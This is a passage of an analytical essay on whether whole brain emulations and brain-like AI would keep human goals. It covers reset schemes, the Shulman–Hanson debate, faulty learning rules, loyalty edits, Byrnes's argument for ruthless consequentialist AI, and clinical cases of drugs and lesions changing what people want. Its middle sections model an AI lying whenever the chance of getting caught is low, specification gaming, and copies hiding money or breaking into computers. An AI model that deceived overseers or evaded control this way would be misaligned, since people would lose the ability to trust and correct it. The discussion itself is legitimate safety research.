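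A simple model illustrates how much regular resets could limit drift. Suppose an emulation's goals move a small distance in a random direction each hour. Many of these steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the time. If one hour produces one unit of drift, 10,000 hours produce $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units. If the operator resets the emulation every 10 hours, it typically drifts $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ units before each reset, about 32 times less.

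The reset also limits the worst cases. A million emulations each working for 10,000 hours would go through a billion ten-hour runs. If the drift follows a bell curve, the most extreme run would end about 19 units from the start, far less than the typical drift of an emulation that was never reset.

Real drift might not be random. If the work pushed an emulation steadily in one direction, as the manager's power did, drift would grow in proportion to time, and resetting every 10 hours would cut it by a factor of 1,000. But if the person's character tended to recover from disturbances, their goals might not move far even without resets, so resetting would help the operator much less. Resets also wouldn't protect against a change that takes minutes, such as a copy's decision to rebel when it learns what happened to the others.

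Resets have a serious drawback, because a copy that returns to its saved state every 10 hours loses everything it learned in that time. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after the emulation has learned what it needs for a job, but that snapshot also contains any drift that happened during the learning. In the random model, a 400-hour course produces 20 units of drift. A lineage that takes ten such courses in a row drifts by about 63 units, even if the operator resets it every day between courses. The operator can test each new snapshot, but only for problems that somebody has thought of.

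The saved state may also contain a fault from the beginning, which the resets would preserve. The volunteer may have had a prejudice that the tests missed, or the operator may have saved them in an unusually ruthless mood because the volunteer was getting so much done. A company that employs a thousand different people can expect some of them to object to a bad order, but if it employs a thousand copies of one person, probably either nearly all of them will object or hardly any will. A living person with the same fault might eventually meet someone who changed their mind, but the copies will be reset before that can happen.

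Shulman warns that a government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, perhaps as many copies as there are other residents, and reset them all regularly. It could use them to defend a liberal constitution or to create what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Some dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Emulated soldiers reset to the same saved state each morning could not come to doubt their orders over several months of protests.

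The same technique could help countries that don't trust each other. Shulman imagines inspection teams made up of copies from each country's lineage, which search for banned weapons together. They can send only short, public messages, and they return to a saved state when they finish, so they can report violations without taking home military secrets. He thinks superorganisms could use such methods to unite under one global authority. That would reduce the danger from unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a world government with bad values, which is why he wants people to select and test the first emulations carefully.

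### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that shared values help people cooperate but doubts that they help enough to produce superorganisms on a large scale. He points out that successful organisations tend to have strong loyalty within small groups and much less within large ones. Members of a company usually have more in common than citizens of a country. If shared values were as useful and as easy to achieve as Shulman's argument requires, one would expect both evolution and human history to have produced more of them.

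Shulman could answer that neither evolution nor history had the ability to copy a mind. Hanson replies that even with copying, it wouldn't be easy to keep values shared. He thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as something like a small file that an operator can put unchanged into every copy, but they may be mixed up with everything else the mind knows. Copies that adapt to different jobs may come to value different things, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work.

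Resetting every copy to one saved state would keep their values from diverging, but Hanson argues that it would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy spends a year learning tax law and another spends it learning surgery, there may be no easy way to combine them into one mind that knows both. The operator could keep the copy that does best on average, but it would be worse at each job than a specialist. A rival that let its copies specialise might win the market, even though those copies' values diverged.

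Hanson also thinks emulations could get most of the benefits of a superorganism through property, contracts and trade. A person could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. He compares the copies' situation to that of farmers, who have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land. Selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but that is a much smaller change than total devotion to a group.

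A commenter on Hanson's post added that shared values are not enough to form a superorganism. A thousand copies of a psychopath would have identical values and still betray one another, because each would care only about itself. A superorganism needs members who put the group first, which is a rarer quality.

Hanson argues convincingly against the idea that one lineage would inevitably take over the world. He concedes that all the workers in one occupation might be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to agree on values, but he sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination at larger scales.

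But his alternative does little to prevent competition from changing values. An emulation that dies when it can't pay its rent faces the same pressure as the lineages in the 5% example, and contracts would not stop a slightly more ruthless variant from outbidding the others. Contracts also depend on copies keeping their original's promise. A copy that agreed to die when its money ran out might change its mind when that happened. If many copies did, someone would have to enforce the agreement, and the copies would have a reason to hide money or break into other computers.

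Both of them assume a market that may never exist. Wages fall to the cost of hardware only if emulations are cheap, anyone can make more of them, and no government or monopoly limits the number. At the $40,000 an hour estimated in the previous section, hardly anyone would hire one. A company that owned the only working emulation could charge high prices, and no rivals would force it to accept risky alterations, though it would have complete control over the copies. Regulation looks hopeless in Shulman's argument because of rapid economic growth, which is also only a prediction. Slower growth would give governments more time to agree on rules. For example, emulations could have a legal right to enough computing power to keep running, so that a lineage could turn down a profitable change to its values and survive.

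## How inaccurate, altered or partial copies could acquire other goals

An emulation could pass every test on its first day and still become a different person over the following years if its model of the brain is wrong. Its makers may have misjudged how synapses change, filled gaps in their data with machine learning, or edited the copy on purpose. A company might also copy only the parts of the brain that learn and leave out the parts that make people care about one another.

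### Errors in the learning rules

A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and scientists have had good equations for this for decades. Learning involves changes that take from minutes to weeks or longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on whether emulation could make advanced AI safer, points out that the slower the change, the more complicated its chemistry and the less scientists know about it.

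The memo also argues that the brain's fast responses are harder to disrupt than its learning. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, whereas drugs that leave the wiring intact can alter mood and memory. The comparison is a little unfair, since losing some neurons differs from modelling every neuron slightly wrongly. But it suggests that an emulation with faulty learning rules would still speak coherently. It would start as a recognisable copy of the volunteer and gradually acquire a different personality, as someone might on a long course of a drug. The errors might even push it into states that no living brain can reach.

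Suppose the rules have a small bias, so that one learned quantity, such as how much the emulation values praise, grows 0.1% too much each day. After a year it will be 44% too large ($1.001^{365} \approx 1.44$). After a three-month trial it would be only 9% too large, which testers could easily miss, because people who answered the same survey questions two weeks apart gave the same answers only about 81% of the time. The memo's schedule for a crash programme run by very capable AI allows two to four months to scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour.

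The same bias in the other direction would shrink the emulation's concern for harm. In the factory example, the weight on each injured person has to fall from 1 to 0.02 before the system chooses the harmful plan. If the weight falls by 0.1% a day, this takes nearly eleven years, or a little over two calendar years for an emulation running at five times normal speed.

All the copies would have the same faulty rules, so a thousand of them would tend to drift in the same direction, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal the drift. Comparing them with a copy saved on the first day would show that they had changed, but not whether the living volunteer would have changed in the same way.

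A living brain corrects many errors of this kind. For example, neurons that fire too much gradually weaken their inputs. Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 1, the bias adds a fraction $b$ of its current value each day, and a correcting process removes a fraction $k$ of the excess. The quantity settles where these cancel out, at

$$x = \frac{k}{k-b}$$

With $b = 0.001$ and $k = 0.01$, it settles at 1.11, so the error never exceeds about 11%. With $k = 0.1$, the error stays near 1%. If $k$ is smaller than $b$, correction is too weak and the error keeps growing.

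The correcting process is a slow learning rule, so it is among those modellers are most likely to get wrong. It may also fail to restore the balance between a neuron's inputs, because a neuron that weakens its inputs weakens them all by roughly the same proportion. For example, if a neuron has two inputs that should each have a strength of 1, and the bias has raised one of them to 1.44, scaling them back to a total of 2 gives about 1.18 and 0.82. The neuron's overall activity is normal again, but one input still counts for 44% more than the other. If one input carried the volunteer's ambition and the other their concern for people, the balance between them would still be wrong.

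Experience also corrects some errors. An emulation that overestimates how long a job will take finds out when it finishes early. But experience provides no similar check on how much it cares about something. If it values praise too much, receiving praise won't reveal the mistake. Friends might complain, as they might with a living person, if the emulation still talks to anyone who knew the original.

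To find the right rules, researchers would have to observe how each type of neuron changes over a set time, given its starting state and inputs. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then destroy them to read the result. The memo estimates that a million of these measurements would cost roughly $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a person who sleeps, gets stressed and falls in love. Simulating the molecules instead would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement.

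### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Where researchers can't measure a rule, they can use a trained network in its place. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour in small animals, then using that relationship to fill in values for larger brains. A synapse's size indicates its strength at the time of the scan, but the network would also have to predict how the synapse will change over the next month.

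Recordings of individual human neurons last for minutes, so a network trained on them can't learn what happens over weeks. It might match a person closely for thirty seconds and then start to diverge, because it would learn something different from those thirty seconds than the person would.

Suppose the volunteer snaps at a colleague, sees her wince, and is gentler next time. The volunteer could be following a rule of learning to avoid hurting people, or one of learning to avoid seeing people wince. A short recording would fit both rules equally well, so training could produce either. An emulation with the second rule might discover, months later, that it can avoid seeing people wince by sending bad news by email.

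Researchers could train on longer stretches of behaviour, but they would need some way to score it. They could score whether an emulation finished its work much more easily than whether it learned from the work as the volunteer would have. Each gap they fill by rewarding useful output could therefore make the system more capable without making it any more like the volunteer. In an extreme example, training produced walking in a fly's body even though the brain controlling it was the worm's.

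The risk that a neural network will change an emulation's goals depends on which gap in the emulation it fills. A network that reconstructs a torn slice of tissue is unlikely to change them, and researchers can test it on intact slices. The risk is greater when a network replaces the rules for learning from reward, because it then affects every goal the emulation acquires afterwards.

Machine learning could also replace parts of a working emulation. An operator paying $40,000 an hour would want a cheaper version, and might train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation. The 2026 memo cites an estimate that $10^{15}$ operations per second could match the brain's cognitive work, which is several hundred times less than a detailed emulation would need. Its author guesses that imitating the next few seconds of behaviour would take fairly little computation,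 but doubts that anyone could faithfully imitate how a person's beliefs develop over months or years. The operator might first have to run the original emulation through those years to collect examples. A company in a hurry would probably skip that step and sell a version that had passed only short tests.

### Edits to make a copy cheaper, smarter, calmer or more loyal

The simplest way to alter an emulation is to delete parts of it. The memo suggests that removing the weakest 50–90% of synapses might cut the memory an emulation needs by a factor of two to ten. Its central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation already assumes some removal. Without any, an emulation would need about 40,000 chips and cost about $80,000 an hour. Nobody has tested removing synapses this way on a detailed brain model. A weak synapse may make no difference on an ordinary working day but still influence how a person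 reacts to something rare, such as an order to do something cruel.

Making an emulation smarter is a much bigger change. The memo's author thinks engineers would find it harder to understand the effects of such edits in a copied brain than in a system whose design they controlled. At a 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that some emulations might be highly capable but not quite human. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that he also asked what would happen if sacrificing part of an emulation's humanity gave it some other advantage. In a competitive market, somebody would probably make that sacrifice.

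An emulation might also edit itself, with each version approving the next. Suppose each version accepts only edits that preserve at least 98% of its current concern for others. After 50 edits, the emulation could have as little as $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, of the original's concern. Requiring a copy saved before the first edit to approve every change would prevent this in principle. But that copy might not understand what a much smarter version was doing, and would then have to rely on that version's own explanation.

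If an emulated volunteer panics on waking up as a copy, the operator could turn down whatever produces the distress. That edit could also weaken the emulation's dread of hurting someone, which may depend on some of the same circuits as dread of being hurt. The operator would see a more cheerful worker and might not discover the other effect until the worker had a chance to hurt someone.

A loyalty edit could cause harm without reducing the emulation's concern for anyone. With a weight of 1 on each injured person, the factory's plan A scores 100 and plan B, which injures fifty people, scores $101 - 50 = 51$. Suppose the edit adds 50 points to whichever plan the owner prefers. If the owner prefers plan B, its score rises to 101 and the emulation chooses it, although each injured person still has a weight of 1.

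An operator who kept the original can undo any of these edits, provided somebody notices the problem before the edited copy has spread.

### Byrnes's account of brain-like AI

A company that wants a capable worker may not need to copy a whole person. It could build a brain-inspired AI that uses the brain's learning methods but has goals the company chose. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers this the main danger from AI modelled on the brain.

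In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) proposes that the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other things, such as calculating the rewards that train the learning parts. The episode notes for his 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, call the two parts the learning system and the steering system. A child's learning system can pick up chess or bullying. Whether the child keeps doing either depends partly on which experiences the steering system makes rewarding, and human steering systems usually make it rewarding to be liked and unpleasant to see a friend cry.

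Byrnes expects researchers to work out the learning system first, because the cortex has a fairly uniform structure, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits with particular jobs. He also says that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a knack for algorithms study how rewards change what the brain has learned, and he wants more of them to study how the brain calculates those rewards. If researchers understand the learning system first, engineers will have a powerful learner but won't know how to make it compassionate, even if they want to.

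The podcast distinguishes two broad ways to deal with this. In controlled AI, engineers could try to give the system goals that keep it under their control. In social-instinct AI, they could try to reproduce something like the human drives behind friendship and guilt, but this needs a much better understanding of the steering system than anyone has.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) explains what he expects if engineers do neither. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) An AI system that can run a company for years or invent a new science can't be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations for its success work in practice. The system may imitate people who do such things, which is how he thinks large language models get most of their abilities. Otherwise, it must have goals and search for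 actions that achieve them. He calls this consequentialism, and he thinks the human brain does it through planning and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

A system that searches for the highest reward will use any method the reward doesn't penalise. Byrnes argues that this makes harmless-sounding aims dangerous. A system rewarded for making someone happy has a reason to drug them, and one penalised for lying has a reason to avoid getting caught.

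Suppose a system gains 1 point by lying and loses 10 if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is $p$, lying scores $1 - 10p$ on average, so the system lies whenever $p$ is below 10%. As it gets better at deception, $p$ falls and it lies more often. Now suppose it also feels something like guilt, which subtracts 2 points whether or not anyone finds out. Lying then scores $-1 - 10p$ on average, which is negative even when $p$ is zero.

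Byrnes thinks evolution gave people social instincts that serve a similar purpose. Programmers would find these instincts hard to reproduce, because a penalty based on what people observe applies only to the lies they detect. The guilt term has to respond to the lie itself, so it must depend on what happens inside the system.

Byrnes supports the argument with the experience of researchers who built planning and reinforcement-learning systems before language models became dominant. He cites a 2020 article by the AI company DeepMind on specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. This is good evidence that designers often write flawed rewards, but weaker evidence about how a general intelligence would treat people, because a program that exploits a loophole in a game has no concept of people.

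### Objections to Byrnes's account

People don't fit this argument easily. By Byrnes's account they learn from rewards and plan, yet most aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts, but people also grow up depending on others and live among neighbours who can punish them. If upbringing matters more than he thinks, a brain-like learner raised among people might turn out decent with fairly simple rewards. Nobody has tried this, and a system that could copy itself or outthink its teachers might stop depending on them quite early.

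The division between the two systems is also his theory, not settled neuroscience. Even if it is broadly right, an adult's learning system has already been shaped by decades of friendships and habits. This is one reason his argument applies much more strongly to a new brain-like system than to an emulation, which would start with both the steering system and everything it had taught the volunteer.

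Other objections are based on language models. The host of the 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* contacted Byrnes after finding that Claude Code, an AI programming tool, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. This is consistent with Byrnes's view, since he thinks such systems mostly imitate people who aren't ruthless. He expects the danger to come when developers go well beyond what imitation can achieve, either by changing language models or by replacing them.

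A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay asked why developers couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things. The commenter reasoned that people are consequentialists with social instincts, so a good enough imitation should share both traits. Byrnes answered by imagining a sealed box in which millions of language models live for thousands of simulated years. To emerge with new sciences, they would need some way to decide which of their ideas to keep. He thinks errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, that selection would overwhelm whatever they had originally learned from people.

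The commenter replied that this describes a poor imitation, because people put in the same box would keep learning and would still be people. This seems a fair objection to Byrnes's claim that imitation can't go far enough, though he can reply that nobody knows how to collect examples of a mind learning over years. The commenter also agreed with Byrnes about the likely outcome, expecting developers to make ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

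Byrnes makes a good case that copying the brain's learning machinery wouldn't copy its kindness. His confidence that the result would be ruthless is less convincing, because he assumes that developers will fail to find a better reward and that their system will become powerful before its bad behaviour makes them stop.

### Whether partial emulations would come first

Some people who worry about AI risk oppose research into whole brain emulation, even though they would welcome an accurate emulation of a trustworthy person. They argue that researchers must learn to make partial emulations before whole ones, and that accurate models of how one type of neuron learns, or of a patch of cortex, will exist long before anyone can copy a person. AI developers could combine these models with ordinary machine learning and scale them up. They wouldn't need to reproduce a person's memories or conscience,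 so they could build strong AI before anyone completes a whole emulation.

On this view, emulation research does harm until it is almost complete. For example, a project might regard a mouse emulation as a harmless step towards a human one, while a competitor enlarges the simulated cortex many times over and trains it to do office work. A neuroscientist at Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, says it wants to collect brain data to help find the brain's core algorithm.

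An emulation project would probably be hard to keep secret, because it would need many specialists for many years and some of them would leave. The project could try to copy the brain without understanding it, by simulating every molecule, but practical proposals save effort by working out which details matter.

Byrnes accepts much of this. In his 2023 essay, he says that achieving emulation before other strong AI would be desirable but is unrealistic, because researchers would learn enough along the way to build brain-like AI first. He adds that emulation might lag years behind, because engineers building brain-like AI can use an artificial part wherever they don't understand the real one. They can also store the AI's memories in whatever format suits a computer chip, while an emulation needs the volunteer's existing memories, which may not survive conversion.

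But he defends connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring. In machine-learning terms, a map of the cortex mostly shows the result of training and reveals the learning algorithm only indirectly. Another map would also add little because researchers already have a vast literature on the cortex and detailed maps of small pieces of it. Much of what the hypothalamus and brainstem do, however, depends on particular circuits that few laboratories have studied, except for circuits involved in problems such as obesity. Cheap wiring maps could therefore speed up research on human drives much more than research on learning.

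Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They object that the cubic-millimetre samples mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think these structures could offer clues for designing better rewards for AI. Their support isn't fully independent, since Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay.

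This defence seems sound for a map of the hypothalamus. It is weaker for a map of the whole brain, which would also give anyone trying to build a partial emulation a cortex to start from. A wiring diagram also doesn't show which circuits produce compassion. Neuroscientists would have to find them with further experiments, probably including checks in people, because Byrnes suspects that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

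Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, and Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, are less worried. Wiley, a Carboncopies board member, reports that at the 2019 workshop they concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. Wiley explains that emulation depends more on reproducing what individual neurons do than on discovering the algorithms they carry out together. Koene had raised the opposite possibility in his opening talk, that such research might reveal the insight that makes superintelligence possible.

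Their argument works well for scanning, because an AI developer would learn very little about intelligence from a better microscope or a faster way to trace neurons. It is weaker for the learning rules, which researchers would have to discover separately and which an AI developer would most like to have.

The 2026 memo tries to put a number on the danger. An appendix, which the memo's author produced with help from the AI system Claude and describes as rough, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring forward advanced AI by about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, put at 3%, by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would pay for, put at 7%:

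$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The 3% is based partly on the history of deep learning. Of 20 important advances, the appendix lists two that neuroscience strongly influenced (both before 1990), five that it weakly influenced, and 13 that it did not influence. More pessimistic assumptions, including a 20% chance per decade of a discovery about the brain that speeds up AI by five years, raise the answer to about four days.

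Critics of emulation can answer that brain research has contributed little so far because it hasn't got very far. The calculation also assumes that emulation research is average neuroscience, although a project trying to reproduce a learning brain is unusually likely to uncover how brains learn. If $100 million had even a 1% chance of producing a discovery that sped up AI by five years, the expected speedup would be 18 days. That 1% is no better justified than the memo's 3%, but a small change in the assumptions has a large effect on the answer.

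Eighteen days would still be a small effect, and at current funding the memo is probably right that emulation research makes little difference to when strong AI arrives. The risk would be larger under a moratorium that stopped other AI development but allowed brain research. An emulation project might then be the best legal way to discover new learning algorithms, and each partial success could give someone a reason to break the ban.

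## Clinical evidence of goals changing when a brain changes

Doctors have seen people start to want different things after a drug, an operation or an injury changed their brains. Nobody can yet observe how a faulty emulation's goals would change. Some writers on emulation already draw on the human cases, as Mandelbaum does with sedatives and the 2026 memo does with drugs that alter mood and memory.

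If the comparison holds, a change to one part of the brain's chemistry should sometimes change what a person pursues without making them incoherent. The use of a common Parkinson's disease treatment in thousands of people has provided a test of this.

### Compulsions in Parkinson's patients

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine, which makes movement slow and stiff. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. These drugs also act on the brain's reward pathways, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

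Early evidence came mostly from case reports and small samples, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. The DOMINION study, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, was much larger. With support from a drug manufacturer, they randomly selected 3,090 patients during scheduled visits to specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about four disorders. MDedge reported these results from the team's earlier conference poster:

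| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |

An odds ratio is the odds of having a disorder in one group divided by the odds in the other. For the first row, it is $(0.17/0.83) / (0.07/0.93) \approx 2.7$. Everyone in the study had Parkinson's disease, so the disease alone can't explain the difference. But the researchers saw each patient only once and did not choose who took the drug. Doctors may have given agonists more often to patients who were already prone to these disorders, such as younger people.

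A Spanish study offers some evidence against that explanation. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compares 613 patients with 179 people without the disease. A questionnaire identified impulse control disorders in 12.7% of the patients and 1.6% of the others, and the risk rose with the dose of agonist. This would be expected if the drug were a cause, though doctors don't assign doses at random either. Patients with these disorders were also more likely to have had one before and to have been impulsive before they fell ill.

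Estimates of how many patients are affected vary widely. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) found figures from 2.6% to 34.8% in the literature. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) identified only 9 cases among 217 patients in Shanghai, after a specialist had interviewed everyone who seemed to have a disorder. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulse control behaviour. But that survey also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication, and a behaviour that patients report may be much milder than one a specialist would diagnose.

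In DOMINION, 83% of patients on agonists had none of the four disorders. If the drug caused the whole difference between the groups, it affected about one patient in ten. The drug probably strengthens an urge that was already there rather than giving everyone the same new goal, and how much this matters depends on the person.

The change often fades when doctors reduce the dose. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, a review, states that lowering the dose usually helps control the compulsions. In the PRISM survey, most of the behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among those who had stopped. Patients who develop a compulsion are probably more likely to stop the drug, so if the compulsions were permanent, they should have been more common among former users.

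This is fairly good evidence that a chemical change can redirect what people pursue, and that undoing the change often helps. The makers of an emulation could cause a similar change by accidentally setting the strength of one class of dopamine receptor slightly too high. The emulation would still know its spouse's name and how to do its job, but it might gamble with its employer's money.

### Deep brain stimulation

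Surgeons can also change a brain with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a small region deep inside it. They use it to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers are trying it for psychiatric disorders. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some Parkinson's patients have become hypersexual after the operation, while others have reported more apathy. The treatment can apparently either increase or reduce a person's drive.

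Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether ethicists had enough evidence to write about deep brain stimulation as a cause of personality change. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agreed that ethical claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert's team wanted could show whether stimulation directly changes people.

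Changes in a patient's behavior after surgery are hard to attribute to brain stimulation, because the operation can also change the patient's daily life and medication. Someone who can walk and drive again may leave an unhappy marriage, and a relative could mistake this for an effect of the stimulation. Doctors may also lower a patient's drug dose after surgery. This can relieve a compulsion the drugs caused, but if the patient becomes apathetic, the cause may be the lower dose rather than the stimulation.

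The literature contains more argument than measurement. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 publications from the past ten years, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and similar texts, ten were interview studies, and only two presented original quantitative data. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, describe the lack of randomised clinical trials as a general weakness of the evidence.

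A stimulator has the advantage that doctors can switch it off. In a good trial, neither the patient nor the person assessing them would know whether it was on, and the researchers would check whether the new behaviour appeared when it was on and stopped when it was off. Without more trials like this, it is hard to say how often personality changes would reverse.

Psychiatric patients also show how hard it can be to decide which changes are for the worse. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* treats some personality change as part of recovery. When stimulation quietens a patient's obsessive thoughts, the patient may act more in line with their own desires. Anyone judging an emulation against a copy saved on its first day could face the same problem. If the volunteer was severely depressed when scanned, they might have wanted the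 emulation to move away from the saved copy.

### Tumours and injuries

The best-known case of a brain lesion changing someone's behaviour is a 40-year-old schoolteacher whom the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described in 2003. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* describes him as charming and intelligent, but he had made sexual advances towards his stepdaughter, leered at nurses and talked about raping his landlady. An egg-sized tumour was pressing on his right frontal lobe. When surgeons removed it, the behaviour faded. In Burns and Swerdlow's account, it returned when the tumour grew back and stopped again after a second operation.

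The timing makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the tumour created a desire or weakened his control over one he already had. Burns told reporters that the tumour might have released existing urges. Other specialists who have reviewed similar cases think most involve a general loss of restraint or a stronger sex drive rather than a new sexual interest. A loss of restraint would resemble the factory system whose goal of avoiding harm weakens while its goal of producing units stays the same.

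Researchers have looked for a pattern across such cases with a method called lesion network mapping. They mark where each patient's damage lies on a standard brain, then use scans of other people to find which regions' activity normally rises and falls with activity at that spot. They compare the resulting map with maps for lesions that caused other symptoms. In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues used the method on people who began committing crimes after brain damage, and found that their lesions lay in different places but were connected to a common network.

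*Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders*, a later analysis of cases that included the schoolteacher's, also found lesions scattered across the brain, but 95% of them belonged to one network. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* found two patterns of injury in people who became aggressive. Of the 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour, 25 were in a group with lesions linked to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. That group's network closely resembled the one already published for crime.

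If these networks are real, testers couldn't make an emulation safe by checking only one "moral region", however carefully, because a modelling error in any of several distant areas might have a similar effect.

But these studies start with people who behaved badly and look back at their brains, so they can't show how often damage to the network makes someone dangerous. In the aggression study, 22 of the 47 people in the prefrontal group had no reported criminal behaviour, even though the researchers had chosen them because they were aggressive. People with similar damage who stayed gentle wouldn't appear in that group. The samples are also small. *The origins of evil* (Dugré and Potvin, 2022) compared the lesions of only 17 people who had become antisocial with 655 control lesions. Doctors are also much more likely to write up a teacher who becomes a sex offender than one who becomes slightly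 ruder.

Unlike a tumour, a stroke or a wound usually leaves nothing for a surgeon to remove, so the change may be permanent.

### Redish's model of addiction

The drugs and injuries described so far alter how a brain works now. A fault in learning could be worse, because it would change what the brain wants a little more with each experience. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) presents a simple mathematical model of how an addictive drug might cause such a fault.

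The model starts with a standard account of learning from reward. The learner expects a certain value $V$ from an action and receives a reward $R$. The difference between them is the prediction error, $\delta$, and the learner corrects its expectation by a fraction $\eta$ of that error. Leaving out delays and any later rewards, the rule is

$$\delta = R - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \eta\,\delta$$

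Suppose a meal is worth 1, the learner expects nothing at first, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After the first meal, $V$ is 0.1. After the second it is 0.19, then about 0.27, and it keeps approaching 1. When $V$ reaches 1, the error is zero and learning stops, so further meals don't raise the value the learner places on them.

Many neuroscientists think brief bursts of dopamine carry this error signal. Dopamine neurons fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward, but as the animal learns that a light predicts the reward, they start firing at the light instead. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the user expected the drug. Redish represented this by adding a signal $D$ that expectation cannot cancel:

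$$\delta = \max(R - V + D,\; D)$$

The error can therefore never fall below $D$. If $R$ is 1 and both $\eta$ and $D$ are 0.1, each use of the drug raises its value by at least $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The value passes 1 after 23 uses. It then rises without limit by exactly 0.01 with each use, reaching about 10.8 after a thousand uses.

Suppose a drug user values an evening with their children at 5. At first, the drug is worth much less, so the user chooses the evening. After about 420 uses, the drug is worth more than the evening, and the user chooses the drug. The evening is still worth 5, so someone who asked only how much the user loved their children would notice nothing wrong.

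The runaway growth depends on the minimum that Redish built into the equation. Without that minimum, a drug that added 0.1 to the error would have a value that settled at 1.1, and the user would overvalue it only slightly. So a small constant error in an emulation's reward signal need not be dangerous, provided the emulation can learn to expect it.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value would really grow forever. In another version, he made dopamine 1% less effective after each use, which would keep the drug's value below 2 in the example above. But the same factor also shrinks ordinary rewards, so the drug can still come to outweigh them. In his own simulations, which used a drug signal of only 0.025, the chance of choosing the drug depended on how often the user had taken it and how good the alternative was. Raising the price also reduced drug use less than it reduced the pursuit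 of ordinary rewards.

In this model, drug seeking doesn't require the drug to become more enjoyable. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes experiments in which Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson watched rats' faces for signs of pleasure and disgust. Changing dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour, but not the rats' expressions of pleasure. In early studies of brain stimulation in people, the stimulation they worked hardest to repeat wasn't always the most pleasant. Asking an emulation what it enjoys might therefore be a poor way to predict what it will pursue.

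### Experiments on the model's predictions

One of Redish's testable predictions was that trained animals would show two bursts of dopamine, first at the cue and again when the drug arrived. Aragona and colleagues (2009) observed both bursts, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, so a single error signal is too simple a description of the brain.

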